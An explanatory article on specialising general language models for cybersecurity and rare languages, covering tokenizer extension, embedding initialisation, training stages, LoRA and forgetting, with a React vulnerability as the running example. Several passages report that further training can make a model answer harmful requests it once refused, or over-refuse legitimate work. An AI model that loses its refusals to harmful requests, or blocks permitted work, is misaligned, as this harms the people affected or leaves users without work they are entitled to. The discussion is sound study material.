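# Specialising general language models in cybersecurity and other vocabularies: gains and side effects on safety

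## What specialised language demands of a general model

Specialisation, or domain adaptation, is the further training of a general language model on the texts or tasks of one field or one language. Security companies take a model that already writes English and code and train it on vulnerability records, threat reports and worked analyses. Research groups do the same for medicine, finance, and languages that made up little of the model's original training text. The extra training changes the model's numerical weights, which also store what it learned before. Teaching a model new vocabulary can therefore change unrelated behaviour, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

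### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often fragments of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A frequent word such as "server" usually has its own token, while a rarer one such as "deserializes" is split into several. The model holds an embedding for each token in the vocabulary, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. The layers above the embeddings add information from the surrounding text, so "virus" has the same embedding after "flu" as after "macro" but ends up with a different representation in each case.

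Training begins with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and this number is the loss: 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then works out, for each adjustable number in the model (a weight; embeddings are weights too), which way a small change would lower the loss. In its simplest form a weight update is

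new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss.

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) used a small learning rate, at most 0.00005, to train *MiST*, a pair of cybersecurity models derived from the open Qwen models, on security text. Each update changes the models only slightly, so the effect comes from many repeated updates.

Pretraining a model to predict the next token produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may well reply with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on requests paired with the answers they want (supervised fine-tuning). Many then train it on pairs of answers to the same request, adjusting its weights to favour the better answer (preference optimisation). The result is an instruction-tuned model.

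Refusals come from these same steps. Developers include harmful requests, such as requests for working ransomware, with answers that decline, and the preference pairs mark the declining answer as the better one. They also include harmless requests that sound alarming, with helpful answers, so that the model does not refuse whenever an attack is mentioned. Companies often put separate filters around a model, but the model itself has no refusal component that a later developer could leave unchanged. Refusing is a tendency to produce certain tokens after certain requests, and it depends on weights that the model also uses for grammar, facts and arithmetic.

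The choice of starting model therefore matters. Ovadia and colleagues built their smaller model, with 8 billion weights, from a base model. They trained it on next-token prediction over rewritten security texts, a stage they call mid-training, then applied supervised fine-tuning, and finally preference optimisation on general data. They had to start the larger one, with 32 billion weights, from an instruction-tuned model, one already trained as an assistant, because no base version of that size was public. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so whoever specialises it has to supply that training. An instruction-tuned model already has refusal training, but further training may disrupt its refusals.

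### One vulnerability, read closely

A flaw in React Server Components, part of a widely used toolkit for building websites, became public on 3 December 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes it in two sentences. An attacker without an account can run their own programs on a server that uses one of four listed versions, because the code "unsafely deserializes payloads from HTTP requests to Server Function endpoints". Deserializing means turning a stream of bytes back into the objects a program works with, and here the server did so with bytes that anyone could send.

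Most of those words are English words with other meanings, which is part of the difficulty. A payload is freight to a haulier, the body of a message to a network engineer, and often the harmful part of an attack to a security analyst. "Patch", "handshake" and "honeypot" also have more than one meaning. In *CySecBERT*, Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues (2024) attributed the failures of general models to this ambiguity and to terms missing from the models' training data. The gap in vocabulary can be wide. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Telecommunications* (2024) reports that SecureBERT, an early security model whose vocabulary was drawn from security text, shares 32,592 tokens with RoBERTa, a general model. The other 17,673, or about 35%, are specific to the security corpus and include "ransomware" and "phishing".

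Further training alone does not resolve the ambiguity. Security text is scarce compared with general text, and *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) points out that many common words therefore keep roughly the same representation. This probably hurts small, older models most. A large model trained on plenty of computing text can usually use context to tell the senses apart.

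Security writing also uses codes from several catalogues. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The digits in CVE-2025-55182, the React flaw, give only a year and a serial number, so a model has to memorise which flaw the code refers to or look it up. CWE, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues types of weakness. Its entry *CWE-502* covers the deserialization of untrusted data in React or any other product. ATT&CK, also MITRE's, catalogues what attackers do. The React flaw fits technique T1190, *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, in which an intruder uses a weakness in an internet-facing system to get into a network.

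People have to make the links between these catalogues. NVD analysts read the references attached to a new CVE record and choose a CWE code for it. They have been falling behind since early 2024, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that hosts the database, moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category labelled "Not Scheduled". Somebody else has to choose the codes for those flaws, which is an obvious job to give a model.

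Severity has its own notation, CVSS. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the React flaw 10.0, the maximum. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) reproduces the string behind that score. The first six of its eight fields are "AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H". Each field records one judgement: the attack works over a network, is not complex, needs no privileges, needs no user action, reaches beyond the vulnerable component, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A published formula converts the eight values into a number. N means "network" in the first field and "none" in two others, while C is both the value of the fifth field and the name of the sixth.

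Reports of break-ins contain even more unusual text. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency response team, reconstructs how several attackers got into one server within days of the vulnerability's disclosure. It contains timestamps, file paths, a command line, network addresses with brackets around a dot so that nobody opens them by accident, and SHA-256 hashes. Each hash is a 64-character fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing one byte of the file changes the fingerprint completely. One timeline entry shows that the server ran a file named "kernal" every minute. The attackers meant it to pass for the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a reader who corrects the spelling loses a clue.

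*Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (Jang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) counted such strings in threat reports for expert readers, in Wikipedia, and in a sample of C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Occurrences per million words | Threat reports | C4 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 16,272 | 404 | 62 |
| MD5 file hashes | 2,651 | 1 | under 1 |
| IP addresses | 2,503 | 15 | 3 |
| CVE codes | 1,225 | 3 | under 1 |

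C4's makers filtered it to keep natural language, so a model trained on rawer web text has probably seen more of these strings than the table suggests. Even so, a model cannot use the surrounding sentence to predict the next characters of a hash it has not seen, so the loss there stays high whatever the model learns. Web addresses are different because people choose them. Jang and colleagues give the example of a download link made to resemble the software site GitHub, and say an expert would spot the imitation.

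The vocabulary also keeps changing after training ends. If a model's training text stops in November 2025, it won't include "React2Shell", the name the flaw was soon given. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites two counts of the vulnerabilities published in 2026 up to mid-November, 100,222 and 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. That is about 300 new records a day. Existing terms can also become outdated. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) split the ATT&CK category "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", so a model trained earlier will give the old label. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) brought the section of the catalogue on company networks to 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, five and four more than in April.

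A language that is rare in the training data, such as Yoruba, poses a different problem. In an English threat report, only certain terms and strings are difficult, because the model has already learned the grammar. A Yoruba newspaper is difficult throughout, because the tokenizer splits even common words into many pieces (the average number of tokens per word is called fertility) and the training data contains too few sentences for the model to learn the grammar reliably. The model may still have learned the subject from text in other languages. For example, a model that can explain vaccination in English may lack only the Yoruba to explain it. When a security flaw is disclosed after training ends, however, the model has not learned the facts in any language.

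### Word, fact and skill

A model can fail on the React record because it lacks vocabulary, facts or skill. Without the vocabulary, it may treat "deserializes" as noise or interpret "payload" as cargo. Without the facts, it may define deserialization but fail to identify version 19.1.1 as vulnerable or 502 as the relevant CWE code. It may also have the vocabulary and facts but lack the skill to use them, for example to fill in the eight CVSS letters from the description of a new flaw.

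Interpreting server logs can take skill that a glossary does not supply. The Japanese investigators had logs that recorded neither the headers nor the contents of incoming requests. They judged that attempts to exploit the React flaw had probably come from more than 100 addresses, based on the path of each request, the software the sender claimed to be using and the size of the server's reply.

Some tests make similar distinctions. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SECURE, a benchmark that separately scores how well a model extracts information from ATT&CK and CWE, recognises questions it cannot answer without more context, and reasons about risk in industrial systems. Recognising that a fact is missing is a valuable skill in a field with 300 new records a day.

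This distinction affects whether to train a model at all. A user can supply a missing fact when it is needed, by pasting the database record into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool, and no training schedule will keep up with the catalogue. A prompt can also define a word or two, but hardly a whole field's usage, and skill is even harder to supply this way. The case for specialisation is therefore strongest for vocabulary and skill, and weakest for recent facts. In practice, the training data mix all three. Ovadia and colleagues, for instance, had a model explain in writing why a given vulnerability carries its severity score, and each explanation teaches the notation, the case and the reasoning together.

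### Why organisations specialise small models

The largest general models already contain a good deal of security knowledge, but many security teams cannot use them, or would rather not, because that means sending data to another company's computers. Ovadia and colleagues cite privacy-sensitive workplaces that require a model to run on their own machines. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, reports from fourteen months of logs that security testers routinely paste live passwords and the names of production servers into prompts, knowing that someone records them. He concludes that only a specialised model on private hardware offers both productivity and confidentiality. His company supplies the logs to selected customers as training data, so he has an interest in that conclusion. It is also too strong, since an organisation can strip secrets from prompts before sending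 them. His stronger argument is that some of the work takes place on classified or isolated networks, from which nobody can reach a remote model.

A model that runs on local hardware usually has to be small. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. But a small model has less room for rare knowledge, and specialisation is meant to make up for that in one field. Specialisation need not take much computing time. Ovadia and colleagues put their 8-billion-weight model through all its training stages in 7.1 hours on a single machine with eight processors, or 56.8 processor-hours. Their 32-billion-weight model took 341.3 processor-hours. These figures exclude writing and checking the training texts, which takes much of the expert labour.

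### What else the training can change

The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the text it is training on. If an update makes the model better at predicting threat reports but worse at long division, the loss does not reflect the decline unless the developer has mixed some long division into the data. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training makes a model lose earlier abilities, and they look for it by testing the model's general abilities before and after training.

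Safety behaviour can shift in the same way. The model may begin to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, or it may refuse legitimate ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Harmful and legitimate requests are unusually hard to tell apart in security, because a request for code that triggers the React flaw reads the same whether it comes from a contracted tester or a thief. Some vendors deliberately loosen refusals for customers whose identity and work they have checked, and they can defend that decision. A developer who only wanted to improve the model's vocabulary may have made the same change without knowing it. The general benchmarks will not show the change, because tests of science or arithmetic contain no harmful requests to refuse.

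## Changing the tokenizer for new words and scripts

Anyone who specialises a model first has to decide whether to keep its tokenizer. Keeping it takes no extra work, but the tokenizer will still split terms such as "deserializes" into fragments. A new vocabulary can give each of those terms its own token, so the same text takes fewer tokens. But each new token needs an embedding that the model has never used, and the developer has to train the model until it can process and generate that token reliably.

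### How byte-pair encoding cuts up a word

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols inside the words of a large text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. The developer chooses only the number of merges.

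Suppose a text contains "hash" five times, "hashes" three times, "phish" four times and "crash" twice. The pair s + h occurs 14 times, more than any other, so "sh" becomes a token. The next merges are a + sh, with 10 occurrences, and h + ash, with 8. After these three merges, "hash" is one token, "hashes" is three (hash, e, s) and "phish" is four (p, h, i, sh). To split new text into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, so "rehash" becomes r, e, hash.

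The merges depend on how often character sequences occur together, not on what they mean. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, give the example of "Osteoporosis", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models splits into O, ste, opor and osis. Tokenizers differ, but one might split "deserializes" into des, erial and izes. A tokenizer that allows at most three digits per token might split CVE-2025-55182, a vulnerability in React, into C, VE, -, 202, 5, -, 551 and 82. None of those eight pieces indicates React, and each appears in thousands of unrelated strings in the model's training data.

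Many current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so no input falls outside the vocabulary. An English letter takes one byte, while a Hindi character takes three. The Hindi word for security, सुरक्षा, has seven characters counting the vowel signs, so it takes 21 bytes. A tokenizer with no merges for the script would need 21 tokens for the word, and one that had learned only to merge the bytes of each character would need seven.

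### What fragmentation costs

*Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that fertility is close to 1 token per word for English and above 2 in many models for Indian languages. The gaps are wider when whole texts are compared. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) ran the same passages in 111 languages through the tokenizer of Qwen3, an open Chinese model. Hindi took over four times as many tokens as English, and Odia about ten times as many. Speakers of these languages pay more and wait longer, because providers usually charge by the token and a model writes one token at a time.

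If a new vocabulary lowers fertility from 2.5 to 1.5 tokens per word, a text becomes 40% shorter in tokens. English specialist prose can rarely be shortened that much. With the Llama tokenizer, Balde and colleagues measured between 1.16 and 1.34 tokens per word in clinical case reports and their summaries, and no more than 1.08 in Indian court judgments. Security prose probably has similar fertility. Its hashes and addresses take far more tokens, but they hardly ever repeat, so they provide no frequent strings to add to the vocabulary.

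Lower fertility does not guarantee better answers either. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue for designing tokenizers more carefully, but note that fertility correlates only weakly with a model's performance.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

To choose which tokens to add to a model's vocabulary, Balde and colleagues trained a new tokenizer on 100 million tokens of medical text, removed the tokens that were already in the old vocabulary, and took the 10,000 most frequent remaining tokens. They also removed any token containing a digit or symbol. This filter mostly removes dates and formatting debris from medical text, but in security it would remove names such as Log4j and T1190.

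New merges placed at the front of the ordered list take priority over the old ones and change how the tokenizer splits ordinary text. Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025), in the eBay study *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment*, found that a method that does this could increase the number of tokens needed for Wikipedia articles as it added tokens to the vocabulary. They put their own merges at the end, which guarantees that no text needs more tokens than before.

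Mehta and colleagues question whether frequency is the right criterion for choosing new vocabulary. They build on a method that finds words the model has already learned to assemble internally. The method takes the model's internal activations after it has read a word split into several tokens, inserts them into a prompt that invites repetition, and checks whether the model writes the word out. If it does, the word is added to the vocabulary. In five languages that the tokenizer fragments heavily, words chosen this way balanced shorter tokenized text and preserved accuracy better than frequent strings did.

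Next the developer adds a row for each new token to two matrices. Each row of the input matrix is a token's embedding, and the model uses the output matrix to score each token as a candidate for the next position. If each row has 4,096 numbers and the matrices are separate, 10,000 new tokens add 2 × 10,000 × 4,096, or about 82 million weights, roughly 1% of an 8-billion-weight model. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, which halves the number of added weights.

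Balde and colleagues reduced the number of added weights by overwriting tokens that the model had hardly seen in training or that its tokenizer could never produce. They found 1,528 such tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,987 in Qwen2.5 7B, which saved 12% and 37% of the added weights. Developers can also replace the whole vocabulary, though this usually loses some performance. In *TokAlign++* (2026), Llama 3 kept 96.5% of its performance on average after switching to the tokenizer of Google's Gemma.

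### Starting values for the new tokens

Each new row needs numbers to start from. The usual rule takes the k old tokens into which the old tokenizer would cut the new one and averages their embeddings:

e_new = (1/k) Σ e_i, for i = 1 to k.

The original tokenizer splits "Osteoporosis" into k = 4 tokens, O, ste, opor and osis. The new word's embedding is the mean of their four embeddings, and its new row in the output matrix is the mean of their four output rows.

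Joshi and colleagues compared this rule with newer ones by adding 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nemotron-3-Nano, a model with 30 billion weights. They measured the loss before any training and again after 50 steps (about 0.42 billion tokens).

| Starting values | Loss before training | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole old vocabulary, plus slight noise | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Mean of the old Hindi tokens, plus slight noise | 10.88 | 4.74 |
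| FOCUS: a blend of old Hindi tokens similar in meaning | 7.55 | 3.28 |
| Blend of the five nearest tokens according to Gemma | 8.10 | 3.22 |
| Mean of the token's own pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| The same, with input vectors rescaled | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| The same, with longer pieces weighted more in the output matrix | 7.26 | 2.72 |

By default, the widely used Transformers library sets a new token's embedding to the mean of the whole vocabulary, so developers who keep the default get the slowest start in the table. Averaging the embeddings of the token's own pieces brings most of the improvement. Rescaling that average helps a little because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, which leaves their mean shorter than a normal embedding.

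A poor starting point mainly slows training. After 500 steps, the best version scored 57.0% on a Hindi knowledge test and the default scored 32.0%, but by 3,500 steps the gap had shrunk from 25 points to 6.4. The loss before training was a poor predictor of which method would do best, so Joshi and colleagues recommend a 50-step trial instead.

Mehta and colleagues reached a different ranking. Averaging did best in their tests for languages in Latin script, but for most others it scored lower than starting values computed from the model's internal activations, in several cases by about 20 points. Joshi and colleagues did not test the activation-based method. Mehta and colleagues also trained only the embeddings, on small samples of text, so the starting values had more influence on the final score. The activation-based method did poorly in languages that the model does not officially support,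 presumably because the model's activations for them contain little useful information. For English security terms, averaging seems a sensible default.

### What the extra tokens buy

Herold and colleagues added 30,000 tokens to the 128,000-token vocabulary of a Llama 3.1 8B model that eBay had already trained on e-commerce text, then trained it for 10,000 more steps. The larger vocabulary required larger matrices, which made each pass through the model 1% slower. Because the same texts now took fewer tokens, they expected a net speedup of 8% on average across 14 in-house tasks, and up to 20% on some.

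They also timed the favourable case, in which the new vocabulary saves 20% of the tokens. With inputs and outputs of 300 words, one processor handled 35.2 requests a second instead of 29.2. With 3,000 words it handled 2.52 instead of 1.95, a larger gain of 29%, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the length of the text. In texts of 15 words or more, the extended model preferred the new tokens about 98% of the time, although it could still have spelled words out in the old ones.

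Its accuracy on English e-commerce tasks barely changed, going from 60.5 to 60.1. The training took just under a day on 480 processors, or up to 11,520 processor-hours, whereas Ovadia and colleagues completed every stage of training for their smaller security model in 56.8 processor-hours. A company with eBay's traffic may well recover that expense, but a security team with one graphics card probably would not.

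Balde and colleagues compared extended models with models that had the same further training but kept the old tokenizer, and found mixed results on quality. Extension gave better summaries in six of eight comparisons on documents rich in fragmented words, but in only three of eight where the reference summaries were rich in such words. It cut training time from 10.5–12.5 hours to 6.5–8.5 hours. In the long NVIDIA run, quality was similar after some 50 billion tokens, with the extended model scoring 63.8% on the Hindi test and the original 63.6%, but Hindi text took 36% fewer tokens. Extension reliably improves speed but does not reliably improve answer quality.

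### Failures that a multiple-choice test can miss

Extension can also damage a model. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, describe how Liquid AI doubled the vocabulary of an 8-billion-weight model from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000. They continued the old tokenizer's merges on multilingual text and initialised the new rows from averages. The mean score on eight benchmarks at first fell from 44.7 to 38.9. Training only the new rows on 600 billion tokens brought it back to 43.7, and training the whole model on another 400 billion raised it to 48.3, though they caution that the gain over the original model may come from the additional training.

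Two variants went badly. When they trained all the embedding rows in the first stage, including the old ones, the model scored 1.8 on a programming test, compared with 43.9 when they trained only the new rows. It also began repeating itself. They think the most likely cause is that the old rows drifted away from the frozen layers that depended on them. In the other variant, they used mostly English text in the second stage, expecting it to protect general ability, but the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems in English, was 27.0 instead of 61.8.

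On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, neither variant did worse than the successful recipe. Choosing among four answers is much easier than writing a solution, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed that both models were broken. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that requires more reasoning, did show that the mostly English variant was worse. It scored 20.6, compared with 35.2 for the successful recipe.

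*Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) also reports worse writing after new tokens were added. The team extended OLMo 3 7B, an open American model, to ten languages and compared it with the same model trained on the same data without new tokens. With ordinary averaging, the new tokens raised the score for translation into English from 50.2 to 52.2, but lowered it from 37.9 to 34.2 for translation out of English, where the model has to produce the new tokens. The team suspects that new tokens get too little training. Permanently tying seven-eighths of each new word's vector to that of its English equivalent brought the out-of-English score back to 37.6, with far fewer added weights per token.

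### How early security models treated hashes and addresses

Earlier security models were built on BERT and RoBERTa, small general models that learn by predicting hidden tokens and are used to classify or label text. CyBERT added 1,000 security tokens to BERT's vocabulary, SecureBERT used a new vocabulary, and CySecBERT kept BERT's. Bayer and colleagues trained CySecBERT on 528 million tokens from blogs, research papers, vulnerability descriptions and Twitter, at a fifth of BERT's original learning rate so that it would forget less of what BERT had learned.

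Jang and colleagues compared these models on six security tasks with their own model, CyBERTuned, which uses RoBERTa's general tokenizer. CyBERTuned came first on five tasks, and SecureBERT won the sixth by 0.753 to 0.750. CyBERT did worse than CySecBERT on all six. The ranking shows that a good security model can do without new tokens, but it does not prove that they are useless, because the models differ in training text as well as vocabulary.

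The old tokenizer's details can matter more. CySecBERT's tokenizer converts everything to lower case, which may explain the model's weak score at picking out names in malware reports. Jang and colleagues chose RoBERTa partly because BERT's tokenizer handles the punctuation of web addresses badly. They also note that the tokenizer of T5, another general model, has no backslash, which Windows file paths need.

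The main novelty of CyBERTuned is how it handles strings that are not language. Ordinary training hides 15% of all tokens for the model to guess, including pieces of hashes that nobody could guess. A common remedy replaces every such string with a label for its type. Jang and colleagues instead left the strings in the text but never hid pieces of hashes, IP addresses, Bitcoin addresses or CVE codes. They did hide pieces of web and email addresses, which people choose. As a side task, the model had to label each token with its type.

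In trials on a smaller corpus, this method scored 0.667 at finding names in malware reports, against 0.648 for ordinary training and 0.664 for replacement. When the models had to fill in hidden security terms near a hash or similar string, this method was 46.4% accurate, against 46.0% for ordinary training and 43.8% for replacement. The gain over ordinary training is slight, but replacement noticeably lowers accuracy near hashes, probably because a model trained with labels in place of hashes handles real ones less well. A developer training a next-token model could apply the same idea by keeping hashes in the text and leaving their tokens out of the loss.

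### When to keep the old tokenizer

Extending the vocabulary speeds a model up only if the reduction in tokens outweighs the slower processing of each one. Smith and colleagues found that doubling the vocabulary of a model running on a phone reduced its speed per token by 9%. They estimate that Thai text, which then needs only a quarter as many tokens, runs 3.6 times as fast. English text needs almost as many tokens as before, so it runs about 9% slower. A team that works with English threat reports is much closer to the English case, unless its logs or product names contain many long, recurring strings.

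CVE codes are poor candidates for tokens. Adding a token for each of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026 up to mid-November would add 2 × 100,000 × 4,096, or about 820 million, weights, equal to a tenth of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model, and the list would be out of date the next day. It is simpler to look up the code in a document collection. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that recognises CVE codes by their fixed pattern and ranks documents containing the same code higher in the search results, so that the model gets the right description even if the user typed only the code.

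Most recent security models probably keep the tokenizer they started with, but the evidence is indirect. Mayoral-Vilches sorts these models by recipe into continued pretraining on security text, training on questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and does not list a new vocabulary as a recipe. Alqahtani and colleagues describe reuse as the default in many projects, often with little justification. Security projects have a fair justification, because security text is scarce. Foundation-Sec-8B, a specialised version of Llama 3.1 8B, had about 5.1 billion tokens of it for continued pretraining, less than 1% of what Liquid AI used to train its new rows alone. Balde and colleagues used only 100 million tokens, but their gains were modest.

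Changing the tokenizer of an instruction-tuned model could also affect its refusals. The model learned to decline requests for ransomware when the word was split into its old tokens, so the developer would have to test whether it still declines when "ransomware" is a single new token. Liquid AI changed its tokenizer before instruction tuning, so later training could repair what the change disturbed.

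## Training on the field's texts and tasks

After choosing a tokenizer, a team can train the model in up to five stages: continued pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Few teams run all five. Each stage uses a different kind of data and a different definition of a mistake, and together these determine what the model can learn from it.

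### Raw text and rewritten text

Continued pretraining keeps the objective of the original pretraining. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), for t = 1 to T,

where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t stands for all the tokens before it, and p is the probability the model gives. Every token counts, so the model learns from whatever the text contains: how analysts use "payload", which products go with which weaknesses, and page footers too, if nobody removes them.

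The training text needs no labels but must be filtered. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) cut about 4 terabytes of scraped web material to the 5.1 billion tokens used to train Foundation-Sec-8B. They avoided ready-made web collections because the usual filters for English text would have removed CVE descriptions. After this training, the model matched vulnerabilities to CWE codes correctly 72.0% of the time, up from 63.0%, while its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 59.3%.

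Mid-training uses the same loss on text that someone has selected or rewritten. Ovadia and colleagues started with 64.7 million tokens of vulnerability records, attack catalogues and guidance. A general model rewrote them as 936 million tokens of textbook chapters, paraphrases, short questions and answers, and explanations of codes and scores, so a fact that occurs once in the source appears in many wordings. The researchers then gave the same supervised fine-tuning to two copies of one base model, only one of which had been mid-trained. The mid-trained copy averaged 62.4 on their security tests and the other 57.6. On nearly every test, mid-training also beat continued pretraining on 2.4 billion tokens of mostly raw text. Some of the advantage may come from knowledge added by the larger model that did the rewriting. That model also graded the rewritten texts, so it may have accepted some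 of its own errors.

### Solved examples and preferred answers

In supervised fine-tuning the model reads a request x, but only the n tokens of the desired answer y count towards the loss:

L_SFT = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t), for t = 1 to n.

If the request is the description of the React flaw and the answer is "CWE-502", the loss is computed on perhaps four tokens. Adding an explanation that the server turned untrusted bytes into objects raises this to a few dozen and trains the model on the reasoning as well as the label. This stage is good at teaching the form of a task: what to write, in what order and at what length.

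Training on a task works better when the model has already been mid-trained on the field's texts. Ovadia and colleagues trained two models on PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, some of them paired with their patched versions. Training raised the share of pairs in which the model judged both versions correctly from 2.2% to 2.8% for the general Qwen3-8B, and from 10.3% to 16.3% for the mid-trained model.

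The common method of preference optimisation is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it compares the model in training with a frozen copy from the start of the stage, p_ref:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

To calculate the loss, we take the natural logarithm of the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed during training, and subtract the same figure for the rejected answer. We multiply this difference by the constant β, map the result to a value between 0 and 1 with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and take the negative logarithm. At the start of training the difference is 0, so σ(0) is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes e² (about 7) times as likely and the rejected one e³ (about 20) times less likely, the difference is 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss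 falls to 0.47. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can also fall when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

DPO mostly teaches a model to choose among answers it can already write, such as a short report over a rambling one, or a refusal over instructions for an attack. It is a poor way to add knowledge. Ovadia and colleagues ran DPO on general preference pairs for 200 steps, at a hundredth or less of the learning rate they had used for supervised fine-tuning. The average security score barely changed, going from 62.4 to 61.7 in the smaller model and from 62.9 to 63.2 in the larger one.

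### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A model can learn from its own attempts at security tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives each a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Ovadia and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for the right CWE code and 0 for a wrong one. For CVSS strings, which describe severity, the reward was the fraction of the eight fields that matched.

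They used a method called GRPO, which judges each answer against the others in its group. Suppose the model answers the React question eight times and names CWE-502 twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an American AI company, writes a simple objective of this family as

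Σ_t (p_learner / p_sampler) × advantage,

where p_learner is the probability that the model in training gives to a token and p_sampler the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. Training pushes this sum up.

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because if all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This probably explains why Ovadia and colleagues got better results at every checkpoint from their mid-trained model than from plain Qwen3-8B, and why its predictions changed less.

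The method also gives the model little information. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt provides about one bit, because a whole answer yields one reward, while supervised training provides roughly one bit per token. In one of its experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each came to 320,000 bits. That is enough for a model to improve its judgement of CVSS fields, but too little for it to memorise a vulnerability catalogue.

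### LoRA: training a small addition

Updating every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the training program also stores a slope and running averages for each weight. LoRA avoids most of that by freezing the original matrix W₀ and training two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank r = 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the original model. The constant α, often 32, scales the addition, and dividing α by r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same at every rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets out the hypothesis behind the method, that the change a new task requires is simple enough for a few directions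 to describe.

Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and swept the learning rate for each configuration. LoRA matched full training on small and medium instruction datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the data held more information than the added matrices could store. It also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, than when applied to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that for full training, so a team that uses the same rate for both will get worse results from one of them.

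LoRA also saves some arithmetic. For each token and each matrix, full training does three large multiplications: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back, and one to find the slope for every weight. LoRA replaces the third with a few small ones. For the matrix above, it needs about 67% of the arithmetic of full training.

### Why old abilities fade

Forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at several rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on general tests. This seems to be because doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the drift in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss with less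 drift.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools and tracked nine older abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. One run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches gained 1.03 points less on the new task than the run a developer would normally pick, but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. In chemistry, choosing the settings by the new task alone added 2.2 points on that task but lost 7.1 points of the old abilities.

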